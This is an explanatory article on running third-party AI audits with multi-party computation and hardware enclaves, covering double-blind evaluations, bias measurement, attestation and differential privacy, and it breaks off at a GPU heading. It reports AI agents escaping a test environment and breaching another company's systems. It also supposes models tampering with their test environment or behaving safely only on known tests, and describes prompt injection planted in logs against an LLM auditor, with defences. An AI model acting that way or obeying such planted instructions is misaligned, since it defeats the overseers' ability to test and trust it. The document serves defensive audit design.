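# Secure multi-party computation and hardware enclaves for AI audits over jointly governed data

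## What an audit over jointly governed data requires

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system by someone outside the company that built it. The auditor asks, for instance, whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent or whether a lender's scoring model treats women worse than men, and needs an answer that other people can believe. Often the model is not the only private input. An evaluator may hold test questions that lose their value once the developer sees them, and a third organisation may hold the only reliable records of who the affected people are. Under joint governance, every owner of an input must consent to each use of it, and no owner can use the others' inputs alone.

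Two techniques allow such an audit when the owners will not show their assets to one another. An enclave is a processor feature that isolates a program from whoever operates the machine. Multi-party computation (MPC) is a cryptographic protocol in which several computers jointly compute a result from private inputs that none of them can read.

### Three audits

Case A is a safety test. An evaluator holds about 5,000 secret test questions, a developer holds a secret language model, and the agreed result is a score. The developer must not see the questions, because a model that has trained on a test scores well on it whatever its real abilities. Such training can be accidental or deliberate. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. A developer who knows the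 questions could also train the model to do badly on them, or to behave safely only on those tasks (*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, 2025). The evaluator must not see the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, because anyone who has them could run a copy of the model. A test that meets both conditions is called a double-blind evaluation.

Case B measures bias. A lender has a file of automated decisions on named applicants but no record of their ethnicity. A public agency has the ethnicity and no wish to give it to a lender. To measure bias, someone must match the two files person by person and compute a number such as the demographic parity gap:

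gap = | average decision in group 1 − average decision in group 0 |

If the lender approves 62% of one group and 55% of the other, the gap is 7 percentage points, and the auditor needs only that figure. The auditor may not need the lender's model either. Goyal, Cen and Ho (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers with known gaps and found that the number of queries and the auditor's computing power mattered more for estimating the gap than access to the classifier's internals. Those were toy models with five input features, so the finding is only a hint about real lenders.

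The demographic example comes from OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, an undated post by a nonprofit that builds software for this kind of audit. OpenMined argues more broadly that an audit is about people, and that the company often doesn't have the data on what happened to them. For example, a film service knows what it recommended to a viewer at midnight but not whether the viewer slept.

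In Case C, an auditor repeatedly asks a yes-or-no question about a developer's internal logs: in the past week, did any of the company's AI agents use a password that nobody had issued to it? The developer won't publish its logs, which contain customers' conversations and trade secrets. The auditor may also have secrets, such as the list of warning signs it searches for. If that list is public, the developer is the only data owner, and the problem becomes whether the auditor can believe a "no" it can't check. OpenMined's tutorial covers a simple, similar case with a hundred-row log of exchanges with GPT-2, an old public model. The auditor writes code against a fake copy of the log, and the owner reads the code, runs it on the real log and releases the result. In that basic set-up, the auditor has to trust that the log is genuine.

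### Who is exposed under the older forms of access

Most outside evaluators work through an API, an interface that takes questions over the network and returns answers from a model on the developer's machines. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this query-only access as typical of current third-party evaluations. The weights stay on the developer's servers, but each question reaches those servers in plain text, and the evaluator has to rely on a contract or a "zero-logging" promise. Some benchmark owners don't consider that enough. The protocol for *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, forbids running its private questions on a model unless the model's host can guarantee not to retain them.

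An API can also leak information about the model to whoever queries it. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used ordinary queries to reverse-engineer features of a model, extract its training data and copy its abilities into a rival. Evaluators often also ask for the probabilities behind each word of output, which make results less noisy. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. Despite these risks, API access gives the evaluator a fairly shallow view of the model. In an auditing game that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while the team with API access did not.

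If the developer handed over the model's weights, the evaluator could run its questions on its own machines and show them to nobody. Evaluators already do this with models whose weights are openly published. For other models, the developer would be giving away an asset that cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train, and a confidentiality agreement does little to control a copy once it has left. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

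With on-site access, the auditor works where the model weights are kept. Governments have long given researchers access to statistical data this way. OpenMined explains that at the US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, a vetted researcher enters without electronics, writes an analysis on a secure computer and leaves without the results. An employee then reviews the code, runs it and sends the researcher the results that pass review. The host sets the terms, which can be restrictive in AI. According to Goyal and colleagues, after OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their seven questions were all agreed beforehand, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information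 from their report.

Access of this sort is growing. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026 for a first phase of embedded evaluations, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges this well short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive had pledged. Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Better terms would help with many audits but not with Case A, because an evaluator who types secret questions into the developer's computer reveals them to the developer.

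The remaining option is a trusted intermediary, a neutral organisation that takes both assets and runs the test. OpenMined objects that a suitable one is hard to find. To combine a hospital's data with a bank's, the intermediary must understand both healthcare and banking well enough to protect the data, but organisations that know both industries usually work in them and so have a conflict of interest. Each additional owner makes the search harder. Even a suitable intermediary holds everything, so both sides are exposed to it and someone has to oversee it.

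### The evaluator's privacy

The developer's exposure gets most of the attention. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that the evaluator's exposure matters as much, and they give the problem a definition. Write P(M) for what the model owner wants to keep private, R(M) for what it requires from the evaluator, and P(E) and R(E) for the evaluator's equivalents. A privacy problem exists when one side requires something the other wants to hide. The problem is mutual when this holds in both directions:

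P(M) ∩ R(E) ≠ ∅ and P(E) ∩ R(M) ≠ ∅

Model owners want to hide weights, architecture, training data and the details of their safeguards, but evaluators could use nearly all of this information. Evaluators would also like a version of the model without safeguards, to find the upper limit of what it can do. They also want to know exactly which version they are testing, since an owner could submit one version for the test and sell another.

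According to Bucknall and colleagues, a developer needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed bounds and handling the model securely. It has no real need to read the evaluator's test questions, but the simplest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator work, which reveals the questions.

It can also reveal the method. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a comparison. The cars' software detected the official test from signs such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure, and let the emission controls underperform the rest of the time. An AI developer would not need software to detect the test, because it usually knows when a test is happening and it keeps control of the system throughout.

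Their main finding is that existing practice protects the evaluator less well than the developer. Some developers offer customers a zero-retention option, but it is unclear whether outside evaluations get it or whether anyone could verify it. So the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and withheld the fully private set. Evaluators also have little power to demand more, because the tests are voluntary and a developer who dislikes the terms can refuse. Proposals for better access mostly favored the developer too. OpenMined's scheme required the model owner to read and approve all the audit code, and two schemes built on zero-knowledge proofs (a way to prove a statement without revealing the evidence for it) assumed that the owner could see the whole audit.

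This position paper bases its finding on a reading of proposals and known practice, not on a count of evaluations. It is also slightly out of date. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced enclave tests of a Google model, designed to keep the evaluators' prompts from Google. That pilot is an exception, though, and evaluations are still generally run through an API.

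Bucknall and colleagues consider two objections to keeping tests secret. The first is that secrecy protects bad tests as well as good ones, so evaluations should be open to scrutiny. They suggest accrediting evaluators, or making less sensitive tests more open. Accreditation seems a partial answer at best, because people then have to trust the accreditor. The second objection is that developers know their own models and could help. After an early audit by the group now known as METR, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can give evaluators more information without seeing the tests, even if the evaluators then waste some time rediscovering what the company already knew. For Case A that delay seems acceptable, because an evaluator whose questions have leaked has to write new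 ones.

### Three tests and an imaginary third party

An audit counts as jointly governed if it passes three tests. The veto test requires that each owner can stop any computation that uses its asset. The secrecy test requires that nobody learns more than the agreed output. The correctness test requires that the result is what the agreed computation gives on the inputs supplied. In Case A, an API fails the secrecy test because the developer learns the questions. If a developer runs the auditor's code privately and emails back a number, the audit may pass the veto and secrecy tests but still fail the correctness test, because the auditor can't tell whether the number was invented.

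These tests overlap with structured transparency. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses that term for enforcing agreed rules about who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. Three of its components, flow governance, input privacy and output verification, correspond to veto, secrecy and correctness respectively. The other two cover whether the inputs are genuine and what a recipient can infer from the output.

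We can judge a method against the tests by comparing it with an imaginary third party that deserves complete trust and that nobody can bribe, hack or subpoena. In Case A, the developer gives this party the model and the evaluator gives it the questions. The party checks that both have approved the same computation, runs it, gives the score to whoever should have it, and forgets everything else. Cryptographers use this comparison to define security: a protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve no more against it than against the imaginary party.

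Better hardware or cryptography cannot correct a false input or a bad agreement, because even the perfect third party could not. If the developer hands over a tamer model than the one it sells, the third party will score the tamer model. If the parties in Case B agree to publish an approval rate for every postcode and ethnic group, and one postcode has a single member of some group, that rate will reveal the person's loan decision.

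### Two stand-ins for the third party

The millionaires' problem, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed in 1982, shows how each technique imitates the imaginary party. In the problem, two people want to know who is richer without telling each other how much money they have.

With an enclave, a chip acts as the third party. The chip encrypts the program's memory so that even the company operating the machine cannot read it. It also signs a report, called an attestation, with a key derived from secrets the manufacturer burned into the hardware. The report contains a measurement of the loaded software. This is a cryptographic hash, or short fingerprint, that changes if anyone alters the program. Trask and colleagues describe a version in *Double Blind Evals* in which one millionaire starts an enclave with an open-source program that accepts two balances, outputs who has more, deletes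 everything and shuts down. Both millionaires check that the measurement matches the program they have read before sending their balances. They rely on the chip being secure, the program being sound, and the machine's operator and the chip's manufacturer not colluding against them.

With MPC, no single machine ever holds the balances. Suppose the millionaires have 70 and 45 million, and all arithmetic wraps round to zero at 10,000, so that 10,070 counts as 70. The first millionaire picks a random number, 4,212, and sends it to one server, then sends 5,858 to another. These numbers, called secret shares, add up to 10,070, but neither server can work out the balance from its share alone. The second millionaire splits 45 into 9,001 and 1,044 in the same way. Each server subtracts the second share it holds from the first, which leaves one with 5,211 and the other with 4,814. These are shares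 of 25, the difference in wealth, which neither server knows. Revealing the 25 would let each millionaire work out the other's balance, so the servers instead exchange further scrambled messages that yield only whether the difference is positive. The organisations running the servers are called the computing parties. The millionaires could run the servers themselves, but if separate organisations do it, the secrecy depends on their not pooling their shares.

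OpenMined's post recommends the enclave as the easiest version to explain, then tells readers who distrust such chips that MPC can deliver "exactly the same outcome" with software in place of hardware. That is easy to accept for two bank balances, since either way the millionaires learn only who is richer. For anything larger, the post names no protocol, running time or set of computing parties. It also doesn't define "outcome", which could mean only the final number. Someone commissioning Case A, with 5,000 questions and a model of many billions of weights, would also want to know how long the computation takes, what it costs, and whom the owners must trust while it runs.

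## Agreeing on the computation and on what it may release

An enclave and an MPC protocol will both run whatever program the owners approve, including a bad one. The owners therefore have to agree on the program, and on the terms around it, before any private data moves. *Auditor in a box*, an undated post about a prototype in which a language model does the auditing inside an enclave, uses the word "plan" for this agreement. A plan lists the inputs, every step of the computation and the outputs, and both parties sign it. For the three audits it might begin like this:

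| | Case A: safety test | Case B: lending bias | Case C: log check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Run the model on every question, mark the answers, count the safe ones | Match the two files by person, count approvals in each group | Look for any password that nobody had issued to the agent using it |
| Inputs | One named version of the model; 5,000 questions | One quarter's loan decisions; the agency's ethnicity records | All agent logs for the week; the auditor's warning signs |
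| Who gets the output | Evaluator and developer | Auditor | Auditor |
| Number of runs | One | One per quarter | One per week |
| Deletion | Everything except the score, at shutdown | The matched file, once the counts exist | The enclave's copy of the logs, after each run |

The parties can disagree about each entry. In Case A, for example, somebody has to mark the answers. If a program inside the enclave marks them, only a score needs to leave it. *Double Blind Evals*, by Trask and colleagues, reports an enclave test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in which staff of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, judged the answers themselves. The evaluator therefore also received the model's answers, which reveal much more than a score does.

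Software can enforce some of these terms. PySyft, OpenMined's program for this kind of audit, attaches an input policy and an output policy to each piece of submitted code, as OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* explains. An input policy can restrict the code to one named dataset, and an output policy can limit it to a single run.

Deletion is harder to enforce. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot in which the enclave shut down as soon as it had sent the results, and the agreed software removed whatever was left. With MPC, each computing party has to delete its own shares, and the others can't check that it did. Sometimes an owner needs to keep data for a later check. For customer conversations, *Auditor in a box* suggests that the developer encrypt each one so that only the enclave can decrypt it. According to the post, the logs would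 still exist and could leak through poor security.

### Mock data

An auditor can't write working code for a file without knowing what the file looks like. The usual solution is mock data, a fake file with the same structure as the real one, like the log in OpenMined's tutorial. In Case B the lender could publish records for ten made-up applicants to show the auditor that surnames come first and that "Y" means approved. The auditor can also test the matching code before submitting it for approval, using an imitation of the owner's server that holds only mock data, as OpenMined's *Code API (.code)* explains.

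Models can have mock versions too. The 2024 pilot ran GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset, and each side supplied a mock version of its asset. Trask and colleagues treat supplying mocks as optional when both sides use a standard interface. An evaluator who already knows that a model takes text and returns text would learn little more from a mock.

But ten tidy rows won't contain the misspelled names and missing birth dates of a real loan file. Code that worked in testing may crash on the real data, or drop a fifth of the applicants without warning. A crash can also leak data, because error messages often quote the line that caused them. The plan can replace error messages with a fixed code to prevent this leak, and release the number of records that matched to help auditors notice missing applicants. The lender should invent the mock applicants from scratch, since a file made by lightly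 editing real records still describes real people.

### Approving code that one side wants to hide

Each owner normally reads the code before approving it. In the 2024 pilot, both sides signed everything that would run, and agreeing took nearly all of a half-hour session. Careful reading matters because it may be the only safeguard. In the security advisory *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, warned that PySyft 0.9.5 and earlier ran approved code without proper isolation and without checking it for dangerous operations. An owner who overlooked one malicious line could have given an attacker control of the server. The Gemini test used a later version, 0.10, which the advisory doesn't list.

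The parties can't inspect each other's code by reading it if the code is secret. A developer's inference code, which runs the model, shows how the model works inside, and an evaluator's marking code can reveal its method. Trask and colleagues address this with allow-list redaction. They observe that even secret code consists of calls to small public functions, such as one that adds two arrays, which reveal nothing on their own. The developer submits its code with the secret parts redacted, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that those parts call only functions on an agreed list. The array-adding function can be on the list because it has no way to send data anywhere, but a function that opens a network connection can't. This assures the evaluator that the hidden code cannot send the evaluator's questions out of the enclave, without revealing what the code does. An evaluator can redact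 its own code in the same way.

This did not fully work in the Gemini test. Google's inference software uses proprietary functions, and replacing them with open-source ones was too large a job for the project, so AVERI could not inspect or allow-list all of the code. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Its assurance that Google's code wasn't copying the questions therefore rested partly on trust in Google, which the enclave was supposed to make unnecessary.

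Even a complete allow-list can permit a harmful program, because functions that are harmless alone can do harm in combination. For example, an evaluator's hidden code could use copying and rounding to write a few of the model's weights into the last digits of the score, which the evaluator is approved to receive. *Attestable Audits* (2025) has auditors share their code and data with a regulator but not with the developer. Someone at the regulator can then read the code, but the developer has to trust the regulator to spot such tricks.

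Parties using MPC cannot easily redact parts of the computation. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes MPC as a way for several parties to compute a function they have agreed on beforehand. Each computing party carries out the same additions and multiplications on its shares, so it needs the full list of them. For a neural network, this list amounts to the architecture, meaning the number of layers, their widths and the operations between them. The weights stay secret because they enter as shares. Cryptographers can also hide the program by feeding it as a private input into a general-purpose circuit, but this adds to MPC's overhead, which is already high for large models.

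Developers want to hide their models' architecture, among other things. So in Case A, MPC normally gives them "exactly the same outcome" as an enclave only if the architecture is already public. But the enclave's advantage has been hard to realize so far. The 2024 pilot left the architecture visible, and the Gemini test required AVERI to accept some code it couldn't inspect, whereas MPC involves no hidden code.

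### What a correct answer can reveal

Suppose the owners approve sound code and the imaginary third party runs it perfectly. The answer can still expose a private input. Say the model in Case A gets 3,900 of the 5,000 questions right, a score of 78%. Someone then asks for its score on the same test without question 17. If the model had answered question 17 correctly, the new score is 3,899/4,999, or 77.996%. If it had answered wrongly, the new score is 3,900/4,999, or 78.016%. In general, if aₙ is the accuracy on n questions and aₙ₋₁ the accuracy with one question left out, then

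n × aₙ − (n − 1) × aₙ₋₁ = 1 if the model got that question right, and 0 if it got it wrong

This is called a differencing attack. Rounding both scores to 78% would hide the answer here, but the attacker could get around that by using ten questions and then nine. In Case B, the same attack exposes a person. If the auditor asks how many of 41 applicants in a postcode got a loan, then repeats the question with one named applicant left out, subtraction gives the lender's decision on that applicant. Each run passes the secrecy test by itself because the auditor learns only the agreed output, but the two outputs together leak the decision.

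An auditor can also deliberately write code that leaks data. A function labeled "accuracy" might return part of the model's weights, or one applicant's record in encoded form. An enclave would run the function as written and sign a report confirming that it had.

Language models add another risk because they can repeat text from the documents they are given. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, ran three small open models inside an enclave, gave them private documents and asked questions designed to draw out the sensitive words. Two of the models leaked every time, and the third leaked 57% of the time. The test was harsher than most real attacks because the attacker knew which words to target. Duddu and He then retrained the models to resist such questions and added a second model that checked each answer and rewrote any that leaked. Word-for-word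 leaks fell to about 1%. Generating an answer took 2 to 3 seconds, checking it took another 8.6 seconds, and rewriting it, if needed, took a further 29.4 seconds.

Duddu and He report a leak rate of 1% to 3% when paraphrases are counted. That figure is less certain, because the judge that counted the leaks was a copy of the model that had checked the answers, and the two would probably miss the same leaks. Timing can also leak information, because longer answers take longer to write and anyone timing the enclave can estimate their length. Duddu and He prevented this by having each model pad its output to a fixed length.

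### Limits on size, questions and groups

The simplest remedy is to cap the size of the output. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB can leave a data center, an attacker can't steal more than 10 GB by any method. A score stored as an ordinary decimal number takes up 64 bits, and malicious code could fill all of them with stolen data. If the plan allows only a whole number from 0 to 5,000, the output has 5,001 possible values and can carry log₂ 5,001 ≈ 12.3 bits. A thief would then need more than ten billion runs to copy a model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 128 billion bits in total. *Auditor in a box* limits the output to the minimum of one bit per run, or one bit a week for a recurring check.

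An evaluator who wants to read the model's answers needs a much higher output limit. Five thousand answers of 2,000 characters each come to about 10 MB, and 1,600 releases of that size could carry the whole model. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that text usually compresses much better than weights do, so a cap on the compressed size restricts a thief more than an honest user. Evaluators who study a model's internal signals pose a harder problem. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would provide those signals without the raw weights and control how outputs are released, but the interface is still an untested design.

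Size caps protect large secrets but do little for small ones, such as whether a lender approved a particular applicant, which a single bit can reveal. Someone therefore still has to read the code in Case B.

Repeated questions also need a limit. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a language model that inspects an owner's files from inside an enclave and answers an outsider's questions with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer reveals at most two bits, so a budget of 40 questions releases at most 80 bits per session. Without a budget, the outsider could recover a secret key by asking about one bit at a time. Rowstron argues that the budget makes recovering a 256-bit key infeasible. That holds for one session, but the outsider could ask 256 true-or-false questions over seven sessions. The auditing program keeps no memory between sessions, so the owner, who issues the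 ticket for each one, has to track the total across sessions.

A common safeguard for statistics about people is a minimum group size, which the *Auditor in a box* prototype sets at three. This blocks requests for the approval rate of an ethnic group in a postcode where it has only one member. It doesn't block the differencing attack, because groups of 41 and 40 are both large enough. To do that, the program would have to compare each new request with earlier ones and refuse it if the groups differ by fewer than three people. A minimum of three is also rather low, because if the lender refused everyone in a group of three, an approval rate of 0% reveals all three decisions.

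### Differential privacy

These limits work only if somebody has foreseen the attack. Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, gives a guarantee that holds whatever else the recipient knows. The program adds random noise to the answer, so that the output looks much the same whatever any one person's record contains. Formally, a randomized computation M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

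Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss, so a smaller ε means more privacy. If ε is 0.5, no output is more than e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely with one version of a person's record as with another. An auditor who thought it 50–50 whether the lender had approved a certain applicant could be at most about 62% sure either way after seeing the output.

The standard method for a count is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale, which sets the typical size of the noise, is b = Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person's data can change the answer. One loan decision changes the number of approvals by at most 1, so with ε = 0.5 the scale is 2, and the noise falls between −6 and +6 about 95% of the time.

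Suppose Case B has 1,000 applicants in each group, and the auditor already knows the group sizes. The lender approved 620 in one group and 550 in the other, a gap of 7 percentage points. If the program adds noise of +2.7 and −1.6, it releases 622.7 and 548.4, and the auditor calculates a gap of 7.4 points. The standard deviation of the error in the gap is 4 approvals, or 0.4 points, which hardly matters. With only 20 applicants in each group, the same noise would have a standard deviation of 20 points, too large to measure a 7-point gap reliably. Because each applicant belongs to only one group, releasing both counts still uses only ε = 0.5. If the group sizes were private, they would need noise as well.

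The noise also defeats the differencing attack on the 41 applicants, because the true counts differ by 0 or 1 while the error in the difference has a standard deviation of 4. An attacker could try to average the noise away by repeating the query. The ε values of successive releases about the same people add up, so ten releases at 0.5 give a total of 5. At that total, someone who began at 50–50 could become 99% sure. The owners therefore agree on a limit for the total ε, and the program stops answering queries when the total reaches it.

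Differential privacy barely changes the score in Case A. On a test of 5,000 questions, the noise shifts the count of correct answers by at most 6 (0.12 percentage points) 95% of the time, and it hides whether the model got any single question right. It doesn't protect the weights, so the output still needs a size cap. Differential privacy is a poor choice for Case C because the auditor wants to know whether even one agent used one unauthorized password, and the noise would hide a single event.

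Anyone who knows the noise can subtract it, so the owners also have to agree on where it comes from. In an enclave, the approved program draws random numbers from the processor's generator, adds the noise and releases only the noisy total. The machine's operator must not be able to choose the random numbers. It also shouldn't be able to restart the enclave to get new noise each time, so the program needs a record of the ε already used, stored where the operator can't replace it with an older copy.

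With MPC, no single computing party may know the noise. There are two common ways to arrange this, and in the one that takes less computation, each party contributes a piece of the noise. With three parties, each draws two numbers from a gamma distribution with shape 1/3 and scale 2 and subtracts one from the other. The three differences add up to Laplace noise with scale 2. Each party splits its piece into secret shares, and the protocol adds all three pieces to the count before anyone sees the result. Since a party can subtract its own piece from the result, the parties should add somewhat more noise than the minimum. A dishonest party could also ruin the count by contributing, for example, 500 instead of its noise.

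In the more robust method, which takes more computation, every party submits secret random bits. The protocol combines them so that each resulting bit is unpredictable as long as at least one party chose honestly, then turns the resulting bits into noise without revealing them. With either method, the auditor gets the same kind of noisy count as from an enclave, but its privacy depends on the computing parties rather than on a chip.

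### A language model as the auditor

Some audit questions require more than a count. In Case C, somebody may have to read a conversation to tell whether an agent had permission to use a password. Shumailov and colleagues propose using a language model as the trusted third party in such cases. For the millionaires' problem, the two people would agree on a model, a prompt asking which number is bigger, and rules that limit each input to a 32-bit integer and the output to "first" or "second". They concede that the guarantee is weaker than MPC's because it rests on judgments about the model and its surroundings rather than on a mathematical proof.

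*Auditor in a box* implements this idea in a working prototype that runs an open model in an enclave. In its main example, a user uploads her chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share of them are about work. The model first checks the company's question against rules that both sides have signed, and it classifies the messages only if the question is within the agreed scope. Ordinary code then scans the result for personal information and applies the minimum group size. The company gets the totals after a final policy check. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a short paper on the same kind of design, adds that any change of scope needs new signatures from both parties.

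The enclave can prove that a particular model gave a particular answer, but not that the answer is right. Rowstron's experiment on the code behind 21 published computer science papers gives some idea of how reliable such answers are. When Rowstron paired each codebase with the wrong paper, the system correctly answered every time that the code did not implement the paper. Three other questions were about the code alone, such as whether it was complete. The swap should not have affected the 63 answers to these questions, but 18 of them changed. Rowstron considers these borderline cases, though an auditor who receives a one-word answer can't tell that a case was borderline. The experiment did not test secrecy, because Rowstron only emulated the enclave and used an outside company's model to read the code.

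*Auditor in a box* handles mistakes through appeals. If the model wrongly flags something, the developer can correct the error in the data that caused the flag, such as a typo, and have the check run again. It can also propose a second question whose answer would clear the flag, such as whether a suspicious name belongs to an internal product. Both kinds of appeal run inside the enclave under signed prompts. A public ledger records the rejected appeals and a short description of each successful one, so there is a public record if a developer keeps editing its data until the flag disappears.

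According to the post, this should resolve "basically any dispute", which seems too strong. Appeals help a developer who has been wrongly accused, but if the model misses a real violation, the developer has no reason to complain and the auditor doesn't know there is anything to dispute. The post proposes handling this by making the model oversensitive and letting appeals clear up the false alarms. The ledger is also an output, and five words chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry about 66 bits, so a plan that limits the answer to one bit has to limit the ledger too.

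The hardest problem is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the model in the data it reads. A developer could plant a line in its logs telling the model to ignore errors. Because the model is open, the developer could test injections on its own copy until one worked. *Auditor in a box* suggests picking one of several models at random for each run, so that an injection would have to work on all of them to succeed reliably. Each side could also put its own secret detector in front of the model. Because the detector's code would be hidden, the post suggests letting it read the data but return only a few bits.

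Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep injected text out, because the model has to read the files, and relies on evidence instead. The owner commits to a fingerprint of every file before the audit, and both sides sign a running record of what the model read. A successful injection therefore leaves signed proof. But only the owner can decrypt the full record, and an auditor who received a clean result would need some other reason to demand that record.

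Neither design has been tested against a determined opponent, and the *Auditor in a box* demo still lets anyone sign in as both parties. For Case C, a safer plan would leave the model as little to decide as possible. Ordinary code can compare every password an agent used with the list of passwords issued to it, and an instruction planted in a log can't change the result. The model would then read only the cases the comparison can't settle.

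## Running the audit in a hardware enclave

Once both owners have signed the plan for Case A, they need a machine that neither of them can see inside. Cloud companies rent out suitable virtual machines (computers simulated in software, several of which can share one physical machine) that run inside an enclave, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP technology. Either owner can rent one. According to Trask and colleagues, whoever launches the enclave pays for it and gains only one special power, the ability to switch it off. A developer could therefore host the test in its own data center, and the evaluator's questions should still be hidden from the developer.

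### Starting and measuring the enclave

When the enclave starts, the chip generates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the virtual machine holds in memory. The key stays in dedicated hardware that no software, including the cloud company's, can read. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk, with keys that exist only in the protected memory, so an engineer who copied the disk couldn't read the data.

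This keeps the operator out, but the evaluator also needs to know what is running inside, so the machine measures each layer of its software as it loads: the firmware that starts the machine, the core of the operating system (the kernel), the programs that start other services, the software that runs packaged applications, and the application itself, which is PySyft in OpenMined's design. All of these layers belong to the trusted computing base, because a flaw in any of them can undo the protection.

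Each layer computes the hash of the next layer before handing control to it. A common way to chain the results together is

mₙ = H(mₙ₋₁ ‖ H(layer n))

where H is the hash function, mₙ is the measurement after n layers, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Suppose the firmware is layer 1 and the kernel is layer 2. If the developer alters the kernel so that it copies out the questions, the kernel's hash changes, and so do m₂ and every later measurement. The altered kernel can't erase the evidence, because the firmware recorded its hash before it ran.

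A measurement describes only the software that the machine loaded. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote login, where an administrator could wait until the owners had checked the measurement, then log in and change the code. Operating systems for enclaves therefore leave out remote login, along with support for a keyboard, mouse and screen.

Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe a similar gap in Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing programs across many machines. An administrator can use an ordinary command to open a session inside the enclave, with full control of it. The chip doesn't prevent this, because the session runs inside the boundary the chip protects. Their platform withholds decryption keys until the particular application has passed attestation, so an administrator who gets in can't obtain the keys. It also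 disables the functions that would copy the application's memory to a file.

The same limit would apply if a future advanced model tampered with its weights or its test environment during a run, because a measurement taken at loading would not change. Trask and colleagues speculate that the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt at once, which looks too optimistic. Something would have to keep measuring during the run, as a component of ENCLAVEX does for the AI application.

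### The attestation report

Before sending any questions, the evaluator requests an attestation report from the enclave. The request includes a nonce, which is a random number the evaluator has never used before. The enclave generated a public key and a private key when it started. Anyone can use the public key to set up an encrypted connection, but reading what arrives requires the private key, which never leaves the protected memory. The enclave puts the nonce and its public key into the report alongside the measurements.

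The report then needs a signature that the cloud company can't forge. On an Intel machine, according to Schambach and colleagues, the virtual machine gets an unsigned report from a trusted module on the processor and passes it to a small separate enclave, which signs it. Intel's certificates authenticate the signing key. If the secrets burned into the chip leaked, or the manufacturer mishandled its certification keys, someone could sign false reports.

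The nonce prevents an old report from passing as a new one. Without it, a dishonest operator could run the agreed software on Monday, save the report, switch to altered software on Tuesday and send Monday's report again. With a nonce, the evaluator chooses a new number on Tuesday, which Monday's report does not contain.

The public key in the report also protects against an operator who keeps an honest enclave running on one machine and forwards its genuine, fresh report, while collecting the evaluator's questions on a second, unprotected machine. If the evaluator encrypts its questions with that key, the second machine can't read them.

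The evaluator checks the certificates and signature, then the nonce, then the measurements, and sends its data only if everything matches. The developer does the same with its own nonce. In this design, neither has to rely on checks by the other or by a central service. But in both of the tests OpenMined has run with AI developers, the organisations relied on cloud and chip companies for some of the checking.

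### What reproducible builds add

A measurement is a long string of characters, which the evaluator can use only if they know which software produces it. If the developer publishes the source code for every layer and the measurement it expects, the evaluator could compile the code and compare the resulting measurement with the published one. This comparison often fails because ordinary build tools insert details such as the date or a folder name, so two people who compile the same code get slightly different files and completely different hashes.

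A reproducible build removes these differences, so the same source code always produces the same file, bit for bit, and therefore the same measurement. The evaluator can then compute the expected measurement without relying on the developer. An evaluator that lacks the staff for this can ask an auditor or another specialist to do it. Trask and colleagues point out that every honest rebuilder gets the same value, so one person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

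Nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild the lowest layers, the processor's microcode and the firmware of its security processor, because their source code is closed. Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable, partly because the owners must already trust the same manufacturer to sign the report. These layers are also identical for every customer, so a cloud company can't install a special version to spy on one evaluator. The signing key depends on the firmware's security version, so an operator can't pass off an outdated version as a new one. An owner can refuse anything below a minimum version.

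This argument works well when the threat is a dishonest cloud company. It is weaker if the manufacturer's own code has a flaw, because every customer then has the same flaw. A matching build proves only that the enclave is running the published code, not that the code is safe.

### Connecting a GPU

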